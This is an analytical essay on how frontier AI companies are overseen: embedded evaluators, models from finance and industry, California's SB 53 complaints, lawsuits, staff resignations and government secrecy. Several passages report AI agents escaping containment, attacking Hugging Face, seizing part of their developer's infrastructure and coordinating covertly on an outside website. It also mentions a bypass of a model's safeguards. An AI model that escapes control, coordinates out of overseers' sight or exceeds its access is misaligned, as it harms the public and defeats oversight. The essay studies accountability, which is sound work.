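| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
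|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; special rules cover what staff say | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

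An unusual rule prevents Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find proof in the records it can see or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal through an evaluator.

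The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be more serious. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal-only model. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who found similar behaviour in another such model could not tell the public.

Transluce has some protection from OpenAI's influence. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

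Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

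Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms. Before its own pilot began, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

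### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company's staff, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the job.

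METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that these ties have not prevented criticism, but readers cannot know whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have been harsher.

The point about authority is stronger because it would apply to any evaluator. Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out that a government agency sends supervisors into a bank and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved differently when plants could not choose or dismiss them, so even a good evaluator might do better work with more secure access.

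### Three ways to protect a reviewer

Existing institutions have several ways to make a reviewer less dependent on the company. The table compares three of these ways with a voluntary arrangement like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluators | The company | The company, donors or the evaluator | The company |
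| Industry body, such as FINRA | The body hires its own examiners | Member companies, mainly through fees | The body |
| Trust-funded board, such as Meta's Oversight Board | Meta helped to choose the first members; the board now selects new ones, with the trustees' approval | The company, through a trust | The trustees, for misconduct |
| Supervised auditors, under the PCAOB | The company chooses its auditor; a government agency appoints the supervisor's board | The company pays its auditor; listed companies and brokers fund the supervisor | The company can change auditors; the supervisor can bar an auditor from the work |

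#### An industry body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

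Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which sends its own examiners and can fine or expel a firm. A broker therefore can't choose a lenient examiner, which removes one of the main faults of the old system in Gujarat. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk losing or offending one of them. A body for frontier AI might have only half a dozen large members, and unless the law made membership compulsory, each could threaten to leave. The members would also have more influence over the tests, since they employ many of the people who know how to design them.

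Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies should test one another's models instead, Rubio-Licht reports. Competitors have the expertise and a reason to look for faults. But a company whose own models will soon be tested may be lenient, and no company would want to show a competitor its most valuable work.

#### A trust-funded board

Meta's Oversight Board has more protection from the company that created it. Meta pays for it through a trust and cannot dismiss a member for an unwelcome ruling. Two members report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) that the Board has issued more than 200 binding content decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

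That suggests a company will often accept advice it is free to reject, especially when it has to respond in public. However, the figure includes partial adoption and counts a small change to a notice the same as a costly change to a product. The binding rulings also concern individual posts, which usually cost Meta little to restore or remove. A ruling that delayed an AI model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and no company has given an outside board that power.

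Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with funding the company can't withdraw and members who serve fixed terms and can lose their seats only for good cause. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the external reviewers Anthropic chooses for its risk reports. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders retain powers to override it. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how much its approval protects a reviewer.

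#### A supervisor for auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The board decides which firms can audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The law that created it also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. A similar rule for AI might have prevented Anthropic from hiring Accenture as an evaluator.

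Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's supervision does not remove the original conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not require it. The PCAOB's inspections resemble Gujarat's re-checks, but the auditors are not randomly assigned or centrally paid. The proposed FRONTIER Act would work in much the same way, since developers would choose and hire their own government-licensed verifiers.

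Some evidence suggests that inspections still help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom faced no inspection because their countries had kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

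An AI supervisor could go further by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers. This would come closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, and it would be possible even if evaluators were scarce. The supervisor would need the legal power to give evaluators access to the companies, and enough technical staff to recognise poor evaluations.

It would also need some protection of its own. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. In 2025, the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to step down, and she left that July.

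## What follows when a company's account is found wanting?

A reviewer with secure access and guaranteed pay could still only report what a company did wrong. Someone else, such as a regulator, the company's own staff or its customers, has to penalise the company. For most of the 1990s, the American chemical industry had a safety programme under which nobody penalised companies for what they did wrong.

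### Chemical companies that graded themselves

A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

The association's members agreed to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called its enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but had never done so for breaking the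 codes.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. Factories already had to report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government, so King and Lenox did not need the companies' own assessments. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

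King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than others like it. Companies with high scores were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members continued at roughly their old pace, possibly because the programme drew public attention to companies outside it. King and Lenox also thought that membership could act as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look careful.

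The finding that members did worse is fragile. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. That test had little data, though, because it depended on the few companies that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not cover other parts of the codes, such as emergency planning. The results provide no evidence that joining made companies clean up faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

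The nuclear power industry had more success with its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

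Responsible Care later changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the trade association responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. He has an interest in that account, but if it is right, published criticism helped bring in some of the outside checking that the programme had lacked.

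### Promises made under inspection

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some companies had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these companies later complied better with the law.

Companies were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Companies with poor records were less likely to follow through, which weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst performers. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

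The companies chose whether to make the promise, and regulators chose whom to inspect, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between companies that the researchers could not measure. Every site was also subject to a binding law, so the study shows how promises work alongside enforcement but provides little evidence about how they work without it.

The finding about threats can be consistent with King and Lenox, since knowing that inspectors are watching can lead a company to keep a promise it made freely. Salzman, a scholar who was not involved in the study, says in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* that there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance too. Short suggests that activists can act as "another set of eyeballs". AI companies already have a few such watchers.

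### The first complaints under California's law

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety frameworks.

The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

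OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

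OpenAI had explained its reading of the rule in the report it published with the model, so readers at least knew what to dispute. But the company had written the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition. A court could decide those last two questions instead, but only if the state sued. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The second complaint, in September, was easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6, the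 GPT-5.6 preview or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not assess loss of control, which the Hugging Face attack had just brought to public attention. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that might not be enough, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks.

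Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine, and any fine would have been small for a company of OpenAI's size. Critics can also face legal demands themselves. Before the first complaint, OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the Midas Project in its legal dispute with Elon Musk. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had demanded its communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors.

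### Prosecutors turn to older laws

The response to the Hugging Face attack was much stronger. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

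*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. He alleges that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

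The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta's office therefore did not need a new AI law to challenge a company's public account of its safety. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to make sure their reassurances are true.

The suit could also make developers say less. In its August report, OpenAI itself disclosed the warnings it had missed, and another company's lawyers might now advise against writing such a report. Reducing penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly and completely would lessen this problem, as long as companies that hid an incident still faced the full penalty.

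A lawsuit can also establish facts that OpenAI's outside investigators did not examine. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own monitoring had already raised an alert about related activity. The court should be able to establish who knew what, and when, from internal records and sworn testimony.

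Florida sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. The state's Department of Legal Affairs relied on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A penalty a company could easily afford might worry an executive much more if he had to pay it himself.

Officials are scrutinizing other AI companies as well as OpenAI. In September, Bonta said that his office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). At about the same time, reports suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to expand an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

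### Letters from legislators

Legislators can write new laws, but their quickest response to a poor account is usually a public letter. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March, but published a model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and replied that it was honouring its commitments. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so the parliamentarians could do little more than publicise the delay.

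Other companies besides Google have published late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. Under SB 53, a similar delay could now lead to a fine.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026, after researchers reported finding nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's and apparently used the site to coordinate for weeks. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the full extent of its agents' activity and had restricted the outside investigation. He also objected to the release of Astra, which OpenAI had said was harder to monitor than its earlier models.

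His seven questions went well beyond what the investigators had agreed to assess. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked when the company had learned that the agents were using outside websites. He also asked when OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

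Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer. One senator's letter can't compel a reply, though a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. California's subpoena, which came within a week of the deadline, was harder to refuse. Blumenthal also used the letter to argue for his bill to require independent audits, and a poor answer from OpenAI would have strengthened his case.

### Employees who resign

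Employees know more than most outsiders about whether a company's account is true, and AI developers would struggle to replace their best researchers. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to be the first to build powerful AI.

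*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior researchers still at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that developers kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

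Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on the company's published accounts, because he had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that Robinson had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The resignation gives readers a reason to ask how much influence the people who write the reports have over the decisions they describe, though it does not show that any particular report was false.

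A company can survive a few resignations, and the people who leave lose their access and their say in later decisions. Staff may have more influence if they act together without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many of them probably had a financial reason to stay, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

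### Customers and investors

Customers could punish a company faster than any court, but it is hard to tell whether they have. Anthropic still brought in $17 billion in the quarter when it disclosed its models' break-ins, though some customers may have left or decided not to sign up without visibly changing that total. Sales also depend on price and model quality, so a researcher would need to compare renewals at affected companies with renewals at similar competitors before and after a disclosure. Business customers might also stay because moving their software to another model takes work.

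Investors still seemed interested in AI companies in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation close to $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's timetable had slipped towards 2027, but Nolan does not link the delay to safety.

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or omission. A misleading claim about safety could therefore cost a company far more in a prospectus than in a system card. However, investors would be suing over their own losses, so they might care a great deal about a break-in that could drive customers away and much less about a danger that falls mostly on other people.

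### Did public pressure slow training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026, and no regulator is known to have ordered them to. This is the strongest sign that pressure can work without a legal order. Cotra describes the change as a slowdown in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The slowdown is a real sacrifice for the companies if it delays a product.

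Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, whereas Huamani reports that they paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. The difference matters because a company could pause its hacking tests for a month without delaying a new model. To judge how much the companies gave up, outsiders would need to know which training runs slowed down, by how much and for how long.

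The companies also had reasons of their own to slow down. OpenAI's models had taken control of part of the company's infrastructure, so continuing the same training before fixing the weaknesses would have been reckless even if nobody outside had known. Some leaders also seem to have worried about the pace of development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every developer.

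OpenAI also faced the threat of legal action. The state attorneys general wrote to the company two weeks after it first admitted responsibility, and a company that expects to be sued has a good reason to show that it is taking precautions. OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had opposed the state's earlier and stricter bill in 2024, though it says it did not oppose SB 53 itself. The change could reflect public pressure, new concern about the risks, or a wish for rules that would bind its competitors too.

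Evidence from developers that faced the same public alarm but had no break-in of their own would make these explanations easier to separate. If those developers also slowed their training, public pressure or shared concern would be the more likely cause. If only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, and only until they had finished their repairs, the need to fix their systems would explain most of the slowdown.

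On 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI could still have slowed reinforcement learning, as it claimed, because that usually comes later in a model's training. But the new training run suggests that the slowdown was limited, and that the pressure on OpenAI had not stopped it from starting work on a stronger model.

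## Does external oversight need public reasons of its own?

Regulators and auditors can also be careless, biased or open to pressure. Outsiders can notice this only if they know what the overseers decided and why. But some overseers work largely in private, and they have reasons to. In 2026, the US government set up a process for reviewing frontier models before release and told the public very little about how it worked.

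### Seven pages that nobody outside can read

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it.

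The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". They would also help officials choose those partners, who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order said that nothing in its section on the framework authorised compulsory licensing.

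A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished on schedule. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, but did not plan to publish it. The order made the hacking test classified, but not the framework. According to The Next Web, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

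Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It also limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses it.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. ARI (2026) and the other signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted it to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its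 own rules.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and its legal basis.

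On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records totalled 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The government cited national security, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. It applied the national security exemption, which covers only classified information, to the framework, although the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have since classified all or part of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

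### The order that took two models off the market

The government had already used considerable power over an AI company without explaining itself. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

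Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but they had offered only verbal evidence of it. It said the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

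If that account is right, the order did little for security. But the account comes from the sanctioned company, and the government said much less in public. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The department regularly sends similar private letters to chip exporters, but none had such a broad effect before.

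The silence also made it hard to rule out a bad motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the government was singling the company out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the same worry, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Publishing the order and its grounds would have given readers some basis for choosing between these explanations.

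Two weeks later, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Its spokesman told Fortune (2026) that it had "worked diligently" to protect both American leadership and security. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said access would return the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

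The order stopped Anthropic from selling its best models for 19 days, a far heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. It may also have influenced OpenAI. Late in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI launched the model more widely on 9 July. It might have agreed to the limit anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that worried the government.

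An overseer can change what companies do without giving public reasons, but companies will find it much harder to learn from such an order what they should do differently. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Another developer with a similar weakness could not tell whether to delay its launch, fix the weakness or ignore it. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

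### What secrecy protects

The best argument for secrecy is security. Hickok (2026) criticizes the executive order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that a secret hacking test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to pass. If the bypass of Fable's safeguards had been serious, publishing it on 12 June would have shown criminals how to use it before Anthropic could respond. Foreign spies would learn from a list of trusted partners where to look for early copies of powerful hacking tools.

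Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In a voluntary review, they hand over an unreleased model, and they have little reason to do so if competitors might learn how it works. The executive order therefore promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property.

The last argument is that confidentiality encourages candour. An engineer who doubts that the company's monitoring works is more likely to say so to an examiner in private than in a document that might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. People may therefore tell an examiner less if the examiner publishes everything. Even a reviewer that believes in openness can accept some confidentiality in exchange for information, as METR did when it used material from Anthropic that it could not release.

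These arguments justify keeping the test questions, the models and some conversations secret, but they are much weaker as reasons for keeping the rules of the review secret. A company can't give an honest answer to a question it has never seen. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Secrecy can also favour the companies that officials brief. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

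The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing unit, privately evaluated models with developers before release and reported publicly on their capabilities. In June, officials ordered it to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. Developers had cooperated with the unit while it was publishing reports, which suggests that some publicity doesn't necessarily drive them away, though the unit may have left out whatever they objected to most.

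### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have long relied on confidentiality. American examiners read a bank's internal records, question its managers and rate its condition, and the bank can't make the rating public. Supervisors want managers to speak freely, and they fear that news of a poor rating could lead customers to withdraw their money, which might cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent.

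Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published a review seven weeks later under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's board and managers for managing risk badly, and also criticised the Fed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But examiners had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not make it fix the problems quickly enough. They had started work on an enforcement agreement in 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

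Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Depositors, journalists and most legislators could not have known about this pressure. They also could not have asked why so many findings remained open, because they did not know the findings existed.

The review did not blame confidentiality for the failure, and more publicity might not have prevented it. The bank's public accounts already showed large unrealised losses on its bonds, but many depositors missed or ignored them. They reacted only when the bank announced on 8 March that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day, they withdrew more than $40 billion. Supervisors have good reason to worry that bad news can start a bank run.

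AI developers do not face that danger in the same way. Customers who read a poor safety report may move to a competitor, but they have no deposits to withdraw all at once. One of the main reasons for secrecy in banking therefore hardly applies to AI. The weakness in the Fed's supervision could easily recur in AI, because evaluators with excellent access could also find serious problems and fail to press for repairs. Outsiders could examine the Fed supervisors' work only because the Fed released confidential ratings and letters after the bank had failed.

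### Letting outsiders judge the reviewers

Cotra wants AI evaluators to open their work to this kind of scrutiny routinely. She asks them to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, because she thinks most companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to audit. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

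She expects three benefits. First, developers would learn from one another. Lawyers and commercial rivalry make it hard for competitors to share detailed safety methods privately, so researchers study each other's public reports, which usually lack the practical detail needed to copy a method. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less from faster development than company employees do, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

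The third benefit matters most for oversight. If an evaluator reports only that the risk is low, readers can't tell whether the investigation was thorough. Published evidence and methods let other scientists find mistakes. They also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator, which is useful as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make full publication impossible. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which she helped lead, published a description of its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave to the AI agents that analysed the records, so readers can follow the argument from the evidence but can't rerun the analysis. That investigation concerned a past incident, and OpenAI could let outsiders describe it in detail without revealing much about how it builds models. When the most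 informative evidence is also commercially valuable, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, readers can't really assess the evaluator's work.

Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Suppose six evaluators have 12 weeks at a company, and two of them spend the last four weeks preparing evidence for release and negotiating redactions. That takes eight of the team's 72 person-weeks, or 11%. Losing that time matters for organisations that already struggle to read everything they receive, but an evaluator could reduce the work by publishing only a random sample of records and those that most influenced its conclusions.

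Cotra's third argument, which she made about independent evaluators, applies even more strongly to governments, because a developer can end an evaluator's access but must obey an official order or challenge it in court. If the Commerce Department had eventually published its evidence about Fable, outside researchers could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models were just as capable.

### Between secrecy and full publication

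Overseers can publish part of what they know, or publish it later.

| Option | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | The conclusions and the main reasons | Whoever writes the summary can leave out awkward findings |
| Redaction statement | What kind of material is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusion | Readers must trust the person who describes it |
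| Delayed publication | Most of the evidence, after a repair or a fixed period | It comes too late to influence the original decision |

The European Union uses part of the first option, since developers there send the AI Office reports that the public does not see. This option works better if a second body can compare the summary with the full report. Hickok notes that the American executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

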